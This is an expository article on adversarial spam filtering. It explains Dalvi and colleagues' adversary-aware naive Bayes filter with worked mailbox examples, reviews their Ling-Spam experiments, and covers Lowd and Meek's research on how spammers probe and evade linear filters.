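The odds depend on two priors and two message probabilities. Rewording a message does not change how many spam messages there are, so both priors stay as they were. The spammer cannot touch other people's mail, so P(x′ | legitimate) stays the same too. The overall probability of receiving x′ does change, but it cancels in the odds. That leaves P(x′ | spam) as the only quantity to correct:

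corrected odds = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P_A(x′ | spam) / P(x′ | legitimate)]

The threshold comes from the owner's utilities, and these do not depend on the spammer either. (A spammer who sent more mail to make up for the blocked messages would change the priors, but the model has no such move.)

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) starts from a more general formula, in which an attacker might alter messages of either class and the owner is unsure what the attacker will do. Both message probabilities are then sums over possible originals. Under the assumption that nobody alters legitimate mail, the sum for that class has only one term. In the sum for spam, each original is weighted by the probability that the spammer would turn it into x′. If the owner knows exactly what the spammer will do, every weight is 0 or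 1, which gives the 2004 formula, as Gallego Alcalá (2021) also notes in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*.

After the correction, a word's effect depends on the rest of the message, so the filter no longer has one fixed weight per word. Adding "thesis" to a message with none of the three words still lowers the odds, from 0.59 to 0.03, but adding it to a message with "offer" raises them from 0 to 50.67. The academic word raises the odds in an advertisement only because the predicted disguise puts it there.

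### How many originals there could be

By definition, a disguise passes the standard filter. So if the standard filter blocks x′, no other message can have been disguised as x′, and the sum is empty. The owner then only needs to compute I(x′), which takes a single run of FindMCC. If no disguise for x′ is worth its cost, x′ stays blocked. Otherwise its corrected spam probability is 0 and the filter delivers it.

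The hard case is a message that the standard filter would deliver. If the spammer can only add words, every possible original is the observed message with some words removed. Suppose the message contains 100 of the filter's words, each word costs 1 to add, and a delivered message is worth 20. The spammer may have added up to 19 words, which leaves more than 10^20 candidates. For each one, the owner would have to check that the standard filter blocks it and that x′ is its cheapest disguise. Naveiro and colleagues report that with n words in the filter's vocabulary, there are up to 2^n possible originals if the attack is unrestricted, and on the order of n^k if the spammer adds at most k words.

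Dalvi and colleagues avoid most of this search with two results about minimum-cost disguises. Both are easier to see when the spammer needs more than one word. Suppose the lecturer considers a blocked legitimate message only as bad as a missed spam message, so that U(+, −) is −1 instead of −10 and the threshold falls from 5.5 to 1. The standard filter then blocks "offer" (odds of 21.28), "offer, meeting" (1.12) and "offer, thesis" (1.01). One added word no longer gets "offer" through, so the spammer adds both "meeting" and "thesis", at a cost of 1.3. A message that already has one of these words needs only the other. All three kinds of blocked spam therefore arrive as "offer, meeting, thesis".

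### Lemma 5.1: every change must be necessary

If x′ is the cheapest disguise of some original, then undoing any one of the changes must give a message that the standard filter blocks. Otherwise the spammer could have skipped that change and paid less. In symbols, for every feature i that the spammer changed from x_i to x′_i,

gap(x′) + LO(x_i) − LO(x′_i) > 0

where LO is the feature's contribution to the log odds. The gap of a message that passes is zero or negative, and undoing the change has to lift it above zero.

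The owner can check this for each word by adding one number to the gap. At the usual threshold of 5.5, "offer, thesis" has a gap of −1.69. Taking out "thesis" adds 3.04 and brings the gap to 1.35, so "thesis" may be an added word. Taking out "offer" would lower the log odds further, so by the lemma it cannot be an added word. The message with all three words has a gap of −4.64, and taking out either good word leaves the gap well below zero. At this threshold, the message is therefore not the best disguise for any spam, and its spam probability needs no correction.

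The lemma can rule out a word as the spammer's addition, but it can't confirm that the spammer added it. In "offer, meeting", the word "meeting" meets the lemma's condition because the filter would block the message without it. But the spammer would have added "thesis" instead, which costs 0.1 less, and only running FindMCC reveals this.

The lemma also assumes that the spammer finds the true optimum. If coarse rounding leads the spammer to add one word too many, the filter would deliver the message even without that word, and the lemma would wrongly rule out the message as a disguise. An owner who expects such a spammer has to use the same rounding in the test.

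### Theorem 5.2: half-finished disguises

If x′ is the cheapest disguise of x, then it is also the cheapest disguise of any version of x in which some but not all of the changes have been made (Theorem 5.2).

The proof is by contradiction. At the threshold of 1, the lowest-cost disguise of "offer" adds both "thesis" and "meeting", for 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The half-finished version "offer, thesis" still needs "meeting", for 0.7. Suppose "offer, thesis" could be delivered some other way for 0.5. Then the spammer could start from "offer", add "thesis" for 0.6 and continue that other way, for a total of 1.1, which contradicts 1.3 being the lowest possible cost. Similarly, if the shortest route between two towns runs through a third, the last part of it is the shortest route from the third town to the destination.

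The detour through the half-finished version might change the same feature twice. By the triangle inequality, a single direct change costs no more, so the detour's cost is an upper limit on the cost of a real disguise. The theorem also fits the spammer's budget, because if the whole disguise is worth its cost, so are the remaining changes.

The proof assumes that no other disguise of the half-finished version costs the same as x′, so it needs the cheapest disguise to be unique. With ties, it shows only that x′ is one of the cheapest. Suppose three good words, a, b and c, each cost 1 and gain 3, and the spammer has to close a gap of 5. The spammer needs any two of them and picks a and b. If the message already contains a, the spammer needs only one more, and b and c are equally good. If the spammer picks c, the theorem fails. Ties like this are common when every word costs 1, as in the simplest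 of the 2004 experiments.

The result for added words holds if the spammer breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. A spammer who always prefers b to c when the costs are equal will choose b in both cases. More generally, a spammer who preferred another way to finish the disguise would have preferred it from the start. The greedy spammer in those experiments adds words in order of their gain, and has such an order if words with equal gains are also ranked in a fixed way. So the ties need not have affected the results, but the filter's owner has to know the order as well as the costs.

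### From single changes to all originals

The theorem lets the owner start with originals that differ from x′ by only one change. If an original differs by five, undoing any one of them in x′ gives a message one change away from x′, and x′ must be that message's cheapest disguise too. So if x′ is not the cheapest disguise for the message produced by undoing a particular change, that change cannot be part of any original.

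For added words, the search goes like this:

1. Take out each word of x′ in turn and keep those whose removal makes the standard filter block the message (Lemma 5.1).
2. For each word kept, run FindMCC on the message without it. If the cheapest disguise is x′ again, and it is worth its cost, put the word in a set that Dalvi and colleagues call GV.
3. Look for the remaining originals only among messages that lack several words from GV.

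A message with 100 words now needs at most 100 runs of FindMCC. These runs are also short, because if changing one word would get a message past the filter, its score can exceed the threshold by at most the gain from that change. In the tests that assigned longer words a higher cost, the filter's computation took less than 5 milliseconds per message, compared with about 500 for the spammer's.

The third step can still be long, since ten words in GV allow 1,023 combinations, and removing a combination does not always give an original that the spammer would have turned into the observed message. Suppose a and b each cost 1 and gain 3, while c costs 1.5 and gains 6, and an observed message with a and b lies 1 below the threshold. If only a or only b is removed, the message lies 2 above the threshold, and the cheapest fix is to put that word back. If both are removed, it lies 5 above, and adding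 c for 1.5 is cheaper than adding a and b for 2. The spammer would therefore have added c to that message, even though a and b each pass the test alone.

### Two bounds, one of them misprinted

Theorem 5.4 avoids the third step by enclosing the sum between two numbers. The lower bound counts only the originals that are one change away:

lower bound = Σ P(x′ with one change from GV undone | spam)

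The upper bound counts every combination of changes from GV as if all of them were originals. Under naive Bayes, undoing several changes multiplies the probability of the message by one ratio for each, so a product covers all combinations at once:

upper bound = P(x′ | spam) × { Π [1 + r_i] − 1 }

For an added word, r_i is the spam probability of x′ without word i divided by the spam probability of x′. If a feature has several possible earlier values in GV, r_i is the sum of their ratios. The −1 removes x′ itself, the combination in which nothing is undone.

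The published theorem omits the factor P(x′ | spam) in front of the braces. The lecturer's mailbox shows that it belongs there. For "offer, thesis" at the usual threshold, GV contains only "thesis", and r is 0.7448 / 0.0152 = 49. The printed bound is therefore (1 + 49) − 1 = 49. Multiplying it by the missing factor, 0.0152, gives 0.7448, the exact value. The printed inequality is still true, because leaving out a factor below 1 only makes the upper bound larger. But since a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway, a bound of 49 cannot establish that a message is safe to deliver.

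At the threshold of 1, the two bounds are far apart. The message with all three words has a spam probability of 0.0008. Removing "thesis" gives "offer, meeting" with 0.0392, and removing "meeting" gives "offer, thesis" with 0.0152. The lower bound is their sum, 0.0544. These probabilities are 49 and 19 times 0.0008, so the upper bound is 0.0008 × (50 × 20 − 1) = 0.7992. The upper bound is exact here because every combination is an original. The lower bound leaves out "offer" alone, the source of nearly all of this spam.

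Dalvi and colleagues use the bounds as a quick test. The filter blocks a message if the lower bound is enough to justify blocking it, and delivers the message if even the upper bound is not enough. For messages in between, the owner can search the combinations when GV is small, and when GV is large the lower bound tends to be large as well. In their experiments, they used the lower bound for every decision, which they report "works well in practice".

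When the spammer adds words, one original is usually enough to decide whether to block the message, even though the lower bound can miss over 90% of the probability. Let p be the share of legitimate mail that contains the added word. Under the independence assumption, the message without the word is (1 − p)/p times as common in legitimate mail as the message with it. The standard filter blocks the original, so the original's odds are above the threshold. The spammer then changes this spam to x′. If p is below one half, x′ is rarer than the original in legitimate mail, so the odds are even higher. At the threshold of 1, the lower bound gives the three-word message odds of (0.0544 + 0.0008) / 0.015 = 3.68. The true odds are 53.3, but the filter blocks the message either way.

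Only a word that appears in more than half of legitimate mail can make the lower bound too small to block a disguised message, and few good words are that common. When the bound is too small, the filter underestimates the spam probability, which is the safer error because it can let spam through but cannot block legitimate mail. The argument does not apply to synonyms, because a replacement may be much more common in legitimate mail than the original word.

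### The decision rule as printed

The complete procedure is Algorithm 3 in the 2004 paper. For each incoming message it multiplies the legitimate prior by P(x′ | legitimate), multiplies the spam prior by the corrected P_A(x′ | spam), and uses the two products to compare the expected utilities of blocking and delivering. With S for the spam product and L for the legitimate one, these should be:

blocking: S × U(+, +) + L × U(+, −)

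delivering: S × U(−, +) + L × U(−, −)

The printed line for blocking has U(−, +) where it should have U(+, −), so it multiplies the probability that the message is legitimate by the penalty for letting spam through. This is almost certainly a slip, since the paper's general formula for expected utility and its line for delivering both have the correct terms.

A programmer who copied the listing would get a worse filter. It would score blocking as S − L and delivering as −S + L, so its threshold would be 1 whether the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10, 100 or 1,000. The lecturer's filter would also block "offer, meeting", because that message's odds of 1.12 exceed 1. The filter would block 5.0% of legitimate mail instead of 1.5%, and its average utility against the predicted attack would be 0.52 instead of 0.68.

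### Sampling the originals instead of searching for them

The shortcuts above work only if the owner can predict the spammer's every move with certainty. When the weights lie between 0 and 1, the same original may have several possible disguises, and the proof of Theorem 5.2 no longer applies. Naveiro and colleagues instead estimate the sum from a random sample of possible originals. For each original, they simulate the spammer's decision many times with different guesses about costs and beliefs, and use the share of simulations that end in x′ as the weight. They can stop as soon as the estimate exceeds the blocking threshold by two standard errors.

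*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to classifiers that do not supply P(x | spam). The method draws a message from a model of clean mail, draws a class for it, and simulates the attacker's changes to it. It keeps the original only if the result is identical to the observed message. The classifier then classifies the kept originals, and the method averages the results. This would be fast in the lecturer's case, because three words allow only eight messages. With hundreds of words, an exact match almost never occurs, so the method has to accept originals whose simulated disguise is close to the observed message.

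Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, consider using the training examples as the candidate originals, each weighted by the probability that an attack would turn it into the observed input. This needs no search and no model of clean data. But every decision requires the whole training set, and for many attacks nobody can calculate the required probability. They call the memory requirements "tremendous" and turn to a defence that operates during training instead. By comparison, the 2004 method takes few resources to run because it makes a strong assumption about what the spammer will do.

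### The lecturer's filter under the predicted attack

If the spammer does what the owner expects, the lecturer's mailbox has these results:

| Filter | Spammer's move | Spam blocked | Legitimate mail blocked | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.55 |
| standard | adds "thesis" | 0% | 3.5% | −0.19 |
| adversary-aware | adds "thesis" | 76.0% | 1.5% | 0.68 |

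The average utility in the last row is the average of 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 for spam and 0.985 − 0.15 = 0.835 for legitimate mail. The spammer's average payoff per message falls from 19.6 to 4.35, which is less than the 5.1 the spammer would have earned by changing nothing, because adding words still reduces the payoff but no longer gets more spam delivered.

The corrected filter does better than the original did before any attack, with a larger gain on legitimate mail than on spam. It catches slightly more spam because the 1.52% that contained "offer" and "thesis" from the start used to pass and is now blocked along with the disguised messages.

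### Why fewer legitimate messages are blocked

The standard filter blocked the 3.5% of legitimate messages that contain only "offer" because most spam looked like them. Once the spammer adds "thesis" to all of that spam, any message with only "offer" is legitimate, and the filter can deliver it. But it must now block the 1.5% of legitimate messages that contain both words. Dalvi and colleagues give the first half of this explanation for their own results, noting that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so many legitimate messages that used to look like spam no longer do.

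Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common the added word is. "Thesis" appears in 30% of the lecturer's legitimate mail, so "offer, thesis" is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times as common there as "offer" without "thesis". "Meeting" appears in exactly half. If the spammer had added that word and the owner had predicted it, the filter would still block 3.5% of legitimate mail, though not the same messages. A word in 60% of legitimate mail would make false positives 1.5 times as common. As long as every added word appears in less than half of legitimate mail and the independence assumption holds, false positives can only fall.

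False positives fall only for messages that a spammer would have disguised. A legitimate newsletter may look so much like spam that a spammer wouldn't find a message like it worth disguising. The filter then treats unaltered spam of this kind as likely, so it keeps blocking the newsletter.

Naveiro and colleagues found the same effect on real messages. They used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and let a simulated spammer add at most one word to each spam message. Over 100 random splits into training and test mail, their corrected filter blocked significantly less legitimate mail than the standard one. It also had higher accuracy and average utility on the attacked mail than the standard filter had on unaltered mail. They explain this much as Dalvi and colleagues do. The penalty for adding a word was so small that almost no spam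 would arrive unaltered, so the filter no longer had to treat a legitimate message with a high spam score as likely spam.

They also mention another explanation, which comes from later work on different classifiers. Preparing for an adversary may act as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a model from fitting the accidents of its training data too closely. That may have contributed to the improvement on Spambase, but it cannot explain the improvement for the lecturer. The lecturer's word probabilities are exact by construction, so there is nothing to overfit, and the whole gain comes from knowing how the spammer has disguised the spam.

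## Results against added words and synonyms

The correction works well in the lecturer example partly because the example is simple. With real mail, a filter has to estimate word probabilities from a limited number of messages, and the words are not independent. Dalvi and colleagues tested the method under these conditions on two public message collections, with a simulated spammer who attacked in three ways.

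### Two collections of academic mail

The larger collection, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages (16.6%). Androutsopoulos and colleagues built it to evaluate naive Bayes. Publishing a real mailbox would violate its owner's privacy, so they took the legitimate messages from the archives of the Linguist list, a moderated mailing list about linguistics. The spam came from the first author's mail, without attachments, HTML tags or same-day duplicates. Dalvi and colleagues say the list received this spam, which does not match the creators' account. The spam dates from 2000 or earlier, before most spammers faced statistical filters, so it comes close to the clean training data that the method requires.

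Ling-Spam's spam and legitimate messages come from different sources, so a filter can do well on it by recognising messages about linguistics. The dataset's makers acknowledge that the linguistics mailing list is more topic-specific than most people's mail, but they note that it also carries job postings, software announcements and "flame-like responses".

The other collection, Email-Data, has 642 legitimate messages (370 about conferences and 272 about jobs) and 789 spam messages. In *Pruning The Vocabulary For Better Context Recognition*, Madsen, Sigurdsson and colleagues list the words that best identify each category: "paper", "conference" and "deadline" for conferences, "research", "position" and "candidate" for jobs, and "money", "remove" and "free" for spam. This mail is not difficult to sort, since a single number that mostly reflected a message's length was enough to classify 78%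 of it correctly. In *Part-of-Speech Enhanced Context Recognition*, Madsen, Larsen and Hansen trained a neural network on a fifth of the messages, and it correctly sorted 94.2% of the rest into the three categories from their words alone.

Dalvi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each collection into ten parts and tested the filters on each part in turn, after training them on the other nine. They chose the vocabulary by greedy forward selection, which starts with no words and repeatedly adds the word that raises the average utility most.

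### Three ways to change a message

In all three attacks a delivered spam message was worth 20 to the spammer.

- **Added words:** each new word costs 1, so the spammer can afford about 20.
- **Added words priced by length:** each character costs 0.1, which allows about 200 characters.
- **Synonyms:** the spammer adds nothing, but can replace any word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database of English, for 1 per replacement.

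The synonym attack needed a different model of text. For added words, the filter records only whether each word is present, as the lecturer's filter does. For synonyms, Dalvi and colleagues treated a message as a series of positions, each holding one word from the vocabulary. Word order still doesn't matter, but a word that occurs three times counts three times, and a spammer has to replace all three occurrences to get rid of it.

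Each attack ran with penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. Because most words have few synonyms, the synonym attack took as little computing time as the attack in which every added word counts equally against the spammer. Both averaged less than 5 milliseconds per message for the spammer and for the filter.

### Error counts on Ling-Spam

In each cell, the first number is how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed, and the second is how many of the 2,412 legitimate messages it blocked.

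| Filter | Attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| standard | added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| adversary-aware | added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| standard | added words, by length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| adversary-aware | added words, by length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| standard | synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
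| adversary-aware | synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

The standard filter was a fair baseline because it did at least as well on unaltered mail as the best naive Bayes filter that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had trained on the same collection. At penalty 10, the standard filter caught 80.5% of the spam and blocked two legitimate messages. The earlier filter, with a threshold of 9, caught 78.4% with a precision of 99.47%, which also works out to two blocked legitimate messages.

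At penalty 10, the filter had blocked 387 spam messages, but the spammer could disguise all of them by adding words within the budget. When longer words used more of the budget, four messages stayed blocked.

The adversary-aware filter missed 93 messages, compared with the 94 that the standard filter missed before the attack. At every penalty, it missed one fewer when all added words counted equally against the spammer, and the same number when they counted by length. This is probably because the 94 messages that already passed the standard filter needed no disguise, so they arrived unaltered and the correction had nothing to undo. The filter then caught nearly all the disguised messages. The one extra catch may be spam that contained good words from the start, like the 1.52% of the lecturer's spam that already mentioned a thesis.

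Synonyms were a weaker attack on the standard filter than added words. At penalty 10, the filter still caught 73 spam messages, presumably because WordNet had no suitable replacements for their most damaging words or because they needed too many replacements. Raising the threshold from 5.5 to 500.5 let only six more past. But the adversary-aware filter also recovered less against synonyms, missing 164 spam messages. It blocked one legitimate message, its only false positive in the nine tests on this collection.

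### From error counts to utility

With 1 for each correct decision, −1 for each missed spam message and the penalty for each blocked legitimate one, the counts give these averages per message:

| Filter | Attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (deliver everything) | any | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| standard | none | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.540 |
| standard | added words | 0.660 | 0.633 | 0.321 |
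| adversary-aware | added words | 0.936 | 0.915 | 0.887 |
| standard | added words, by length | 0.663 | 0.635 | 0.324 |
| adversary-aware | added words, by length | 0.935 | 0.914 | 0.886 |
| standard | synonyms | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.368 |
| adversary-aware | synonyms | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.842 |

The table includes a row for no filter because Androutsopoulos and colleagues recommend that comparison for any spam filter. High scores are easy to misread when most mail is legitimate. On Ling-Spam, delivering everything scores (2,412 − 481) / 2,893 = 0.667. Against added words at penalty 10, the standard filter scores (2,410 − 481 − 20) / 2,893 = 0.660. This is slightly worse than no filter because the standard filter lets all the spam through and still blocks two legitimate messages.

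At a penalty of 1,000, the standard filter is worse than no filter even when nobody attacks it. Compared with delivering every message, it gains 2 points for each of the 316 spam messages it blocks, or 632 in total, but loses 1,001 for the one legitimate message it blocks.

The adversary-aware filter's utility stays nearly constant as the penalty rises a hundredfold, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, but the result at the highest penalty rests on very little evidence. If the filter had blocked a single legitimate message, its score of 0.887 against added words would have dropped to 0.541, almost the same as the standard filter's score on unaltered mail. The filter blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages in the test, but this doesn't prove that such errors are rare enough. A filter that blocks one legitimate message in a thousand would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes in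 a test of this size, and at a penalty of 1,000 that error rate would cancel out all the benefit of blocking spam.

The same caution applies to the claim that the spammer's changes reduce false positives. The explanation in terms of disguised spam is sound, but a fall from two blocked legitimate messages to none, or from one to none, could easily be chance. A later test by Naveiro and colleagues gives better evidence, because it used Spambase, which has 2,788 legitimate messages, and split the data at random 100 times. The drop in missed spam from 481 to 93, however, is far too large to be chance.

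Dalvi and colleagues report only the filter's utility, but we can calculate an upper limit on the spammer's utility from the message counts. The spammer gains 20 for each of the 93 messages delivered, an average of at most 3.87 per spam message before any deduction for added words. Sending every message unaltered to the standard filter would have averaged 3.91, with no deduction.

### Why synonyms are harder to undo

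Adding a word usually makes a message less likely to occur as legitimate mail, which raises the corrected odds that it is disguised spam. Substituting a synonym can have the opposite effect.

Suppose the lecturer's filter used the model with word positions. "Offer" fills 0.8% of the positions in spam and 0.1% in legitimate mail, so it still multiplies the odds of spam by eight. The rest of the message contributes a factor of 2.66, as the absence of "meeting" and "thesis" did before, so the odds are again 21.28. The spammer then replaces "offer" with "proposal", which fills 0.1% of the positions in spam but 0.5% in the lecturer's legitimate mail. The standard filter computes odds of 2.66 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.53 and delivers the message.

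The filter's owner predicts this replacement correctly. Spam with "proposal" now includes all the spam that used to say "offer", so its share rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while the legitimate share is still 0.5:

corrected odds = 2.66 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 4.79

This is below the threshold of 5.5, so the adversary-aware filter delivers the message too. Given the lecturer's utilities, that is the right decision, because blocking it would also block too many genuine proposals. When the spammer added "thesis" instead, the corrected odds were 50.67. The owner knows the spammer's move equally well in both cases, but legitimate mail that looks like the altered spam is five times as common after the replacement as after the addition.

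Some of the 164 missed messages may also be due to the lower bound, which counts only originals one change away. For example, if a spammer replaces two words, each with a synonym one-eighth as common in spam, the original is 64 times as common in spam as the disguised message. The two versions with only one replacement are each 8 times as common. The bound counts only those two versions, which gives 16 out of a total of 80. This shortfall rarely matters with added words, but with synonyms the corrected odds can be close to the threshold, and then the missing 64 may determine whether the filter catches the message.

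The change of text model makes it harder to tell how much damage the synonyms did. The results include only one set of counts for unaltered mail, and a standard filter that counts word positions might have missed more or fewer than 94 spam messages before any attack. If it missed about 94, the synonyms got 314 more messages through, and the correction stopped 244 of them, or 78%.

Added words got more spam past the standard filter than synonyms did, but synonyms got more past the adversary-aware filter.

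### Email-Data, and filters trained on other mail

For Email-Data, Dalvi and colleagues give the results only as bar charts. The pattern is the same, but the standard filter lost more, and its average utility under attack was negative. The gap between that and 0.660 mostly reflects the mix of messages. Spam makes up 55% of this collection, so delivering everything would give an average utility of (642 − 789) / 1,431 = −0.10. The adversary-aware filter caught a large share of the spam under every attack and did well on legitimate mail.

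Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate changes in mail that are unrelated to an adversary. They left out the class priors because the ratio of spam to legitimate mail is about six times as high in Email-Data as in Ling-Spam. With the Ling-Spam priors, both filters would have underestimated the odds that each message was spam by that factor. The results were "only marginally worse" than after training on Email-Data itself, which they take as a sign of robustness.

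This is a fairly easy test, though, because the two collections are similar. One is a linguistics list that carries job postings, and the other contains conference announcements and academic vacancies, so many of the good words learned from one should work for the other. A filter trained on either might do much worse on the mail of people outside academia.

### A spammer made to measure

The simulated spammer behaves exactly as the adversary-aware filter assumes, because the same procedure, with the same costs and the same standard filter, produces both the disguises in the test and the filter's predictions of them. The experiment is not circular, because the messages are real text, in which words depend on each other, and the filter had to recognise disguised versions of messages that were not in its training data. Rough probabilities from a few thousand messages were good enough for the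 correction to work when the prediction was right, but the experiment cannot measure how often the prediction would be right for actual spammers.

The most obvious omission is a row for the adversary-aware filter with no attack. The only unaltered spam it received was spam that already passed the standard filter or was not worth disguising. The tests never included the unaltered versions of the 387 messages that the standard filter blocks, and these are the ones whose corrected spam probability is zero. The tests also omit spam with other changes, such as words from a different list or a mixture of additions and synonyms. Naveiro and colleagues leave out the same row in their main comparison, where the corrected filter receives only attacked mail, but they then test it against attackers whose beliefs about the filter differ from the assumed ones.

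Later evidence better supports the choice of attacks. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes a comparison by Ozkan and colleagues of four attacks on naive Bayes and another common type of classifier. Adding and substituting words reduced accuracy considerably, while breaking words up or obscuring them had limited effects. Two collections is also more than many later studies used. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite ten studies that they say often relied on only one.

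More realistic mail was hard to obtain in 2004. The makers of Ling-Spam had begun to experiment with encoded versions of personal mail folders, according to *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues. A later study, *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, introduced six collections that combine the legitimate mail of individual Enron employees with fresh spam. These collections keep the messages in order of time, whereas random cross-validation ignores time and may train a filter on spam that arrived after the messages it is tested on. They also let the proportion of spam vary, as it does in a real mailbox.

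The experiments also did not test the effect of measurement costs. These are practically zero for words, so the filter never had to omit a feature because of them.

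## How much a spammer can learn about the filter

The spammer in the 2004 model knows every word probability in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, because real spammers must rely on prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Naveiro and colleagues raise the same objection for security applications in general.

Dalvi and colleagues relied on each side making rough guesses and left incomplete information to future work. A rough guess is plausible for a single number, such as what a delivered message is worth, but the word probabilities are hundreds of numbers that a spammer cannot look up. Lowd and Meek set out to measure how much worse the spammer's disguises become when the spammer doesn't know these probabilities.

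### Learning from test messages

In one model of this attack, a spammer opens an account with the mail provider, sends test messages to it and checks which ones arrive. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and knows which features the filter uses. The model gives every possible message a penalty that depends on how far it departs from the version that would sell the product best.

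The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers:

MAC = min a(x), over all messages x that the filter delivers

Here a(x) is the cost of message x, and the MAC is the lowest cost of any message that gets past the filter. In the reverse-engineering problem, the spammer has to find a message that gets through at this cost. The number of tests can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the filter's description and the two starting messages. If that is too hard, the spammer can settle for a message that gets through at no more than k times the MAC. Unlike the 2004 spammer, this one has no budget and never gives up on a message.

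The spammer does not have to reconstruct the filter to solve this problem. For example, a spammer may know that the lecturer's filter looks for "offer", "meeting" and "thesis" but know none of the weights. The message with only "offer" does not arrive. The spammer sends it again with "thesis" added, then with "meeting" instead, and both arrive. The spammer prefers adding "thesis", so two tests have found the best disguise without revealing the weight of either word.

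Some filters would resist this approach. Lowd and Meek describe one that delivers only two particular messages and blocks everything else. A spammer who has one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of combinations. Naive Bayes is much easier to attack because it is linear, with a fixed weight for each word.

### Features that can take any value

If the spammer can change numerical features by any amount, the cheapest disguise changes only one of them. Suppose one unit of cost lowers the score by 3 through one feature and by 2 through another. The spammer should spend everything on the first, since there is no limit to how far it can go. (Words do have a limit, because a word that is already in the message cannot be added again. This is why the 2004 spammer faced a knapsack problem.)

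The spammer therefore needs to find the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Starting from a message close to the threshold, the spammer changes one feature until the filter's decision flips, then does the same with the next. A smaller change means a larger weight. Each measurement is a binary search, so a few more tests make it much more precise. Lowd and Meek prove that this method can get the spammer as close to the MAC as desired, even if some features cost more to change than others.

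Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the spammer can evade the filter without measuring the weights. Their method picks a cost and, for each feature, tests a message in which only that feature is changed, by as much as the cost allows. If the filter blocks all these messages, it also blocks every combination of changes at that cost, so the spammer has to try a higher one. If one gets through, the spammer tries a lower cost. With 500 features, a starting range in which the highest possible cost is 100 times the lowest, and a precision of 1%, their best version takes on the order of 1,500 tests, compared with 4,500 for measuring every weight. They assume that the spammer can test any combination of values and that the filter stays the same throughout, but acknowledge that this may not hold in every real setting.

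### Words that are present or absent

A spammer can only include a word or leave it out, so each test reveals less than it would if words could be added by degrees. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight matters only in messages whose other words have weights that add up to almost exactly the threshold. Finding such a message can be as hard as picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total.

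Even so, if every change is equally undesirable to the spammer, the spammer can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from the delivered message, which may differ from the spam by hundreds of words, and treats each difference as a change to the spam. The spammer then undoes any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still gets through.

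The proof shows that this process cannot stop too early. Suppose the gap is 12 and the spammer is left with ten changes, although some other set of four would be enough. The four gain at least 12 between them, so the best of them gains at least 3. None of the ten can be dropped, so any nine of them gain less than 12. The nine weakest therefore average less than 1.33, and the two weakest together gain less than 2.67. The spammer can replace those two with the change that gains 3, so the process has not finished. (If the two sets share some changes, the same argument works for the rest.) If the best set had five changes, the strongest might gain only 2.4 and there might be no such replacement, which is why the guarantee is no tighter than a factor of two.

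When all changes count equally, a spammer who doesn't know the weights therefore needs at most twice as many changes to disguise a message as one who does, not counting the tests. The guarantee does not cover cases where changes are measured by the number of characters, as in the lecturer's example.

### The attack on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages labeled by recipients who had volunteered. The filters used almost 290,000 features. Both add up weights, but naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, while maximum entropy chooses the weights together to predict as well as possible whether a message is spam.

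The simulated spammer could not use all 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek gave it one of three word lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Each word added or obscured counted as one change. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list, and each run started from one spam message and one legitimate message.

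| Filter | Word list | Median changes | Most changes | Median cost relative to optimum | Median tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | dictionary | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| naive Bayes | common words | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| naive Bayes | random words | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| maximum entropy | dictionary | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| maximum entropy | common words | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
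| maximum entropy | random words | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

In every row, the median disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more, below the theoretical limit of 100%. The optimum seems to be the fewest changes possible with the same word list, since 34 changes could hardly be within 11% of it if 23 were enough. Choosing from 1,000 words instead of 23,000 made the naive Bayes disguises about a third to a half longer but took about a tenth as many tests. Whether the 1,000 words were common or random made little difference.

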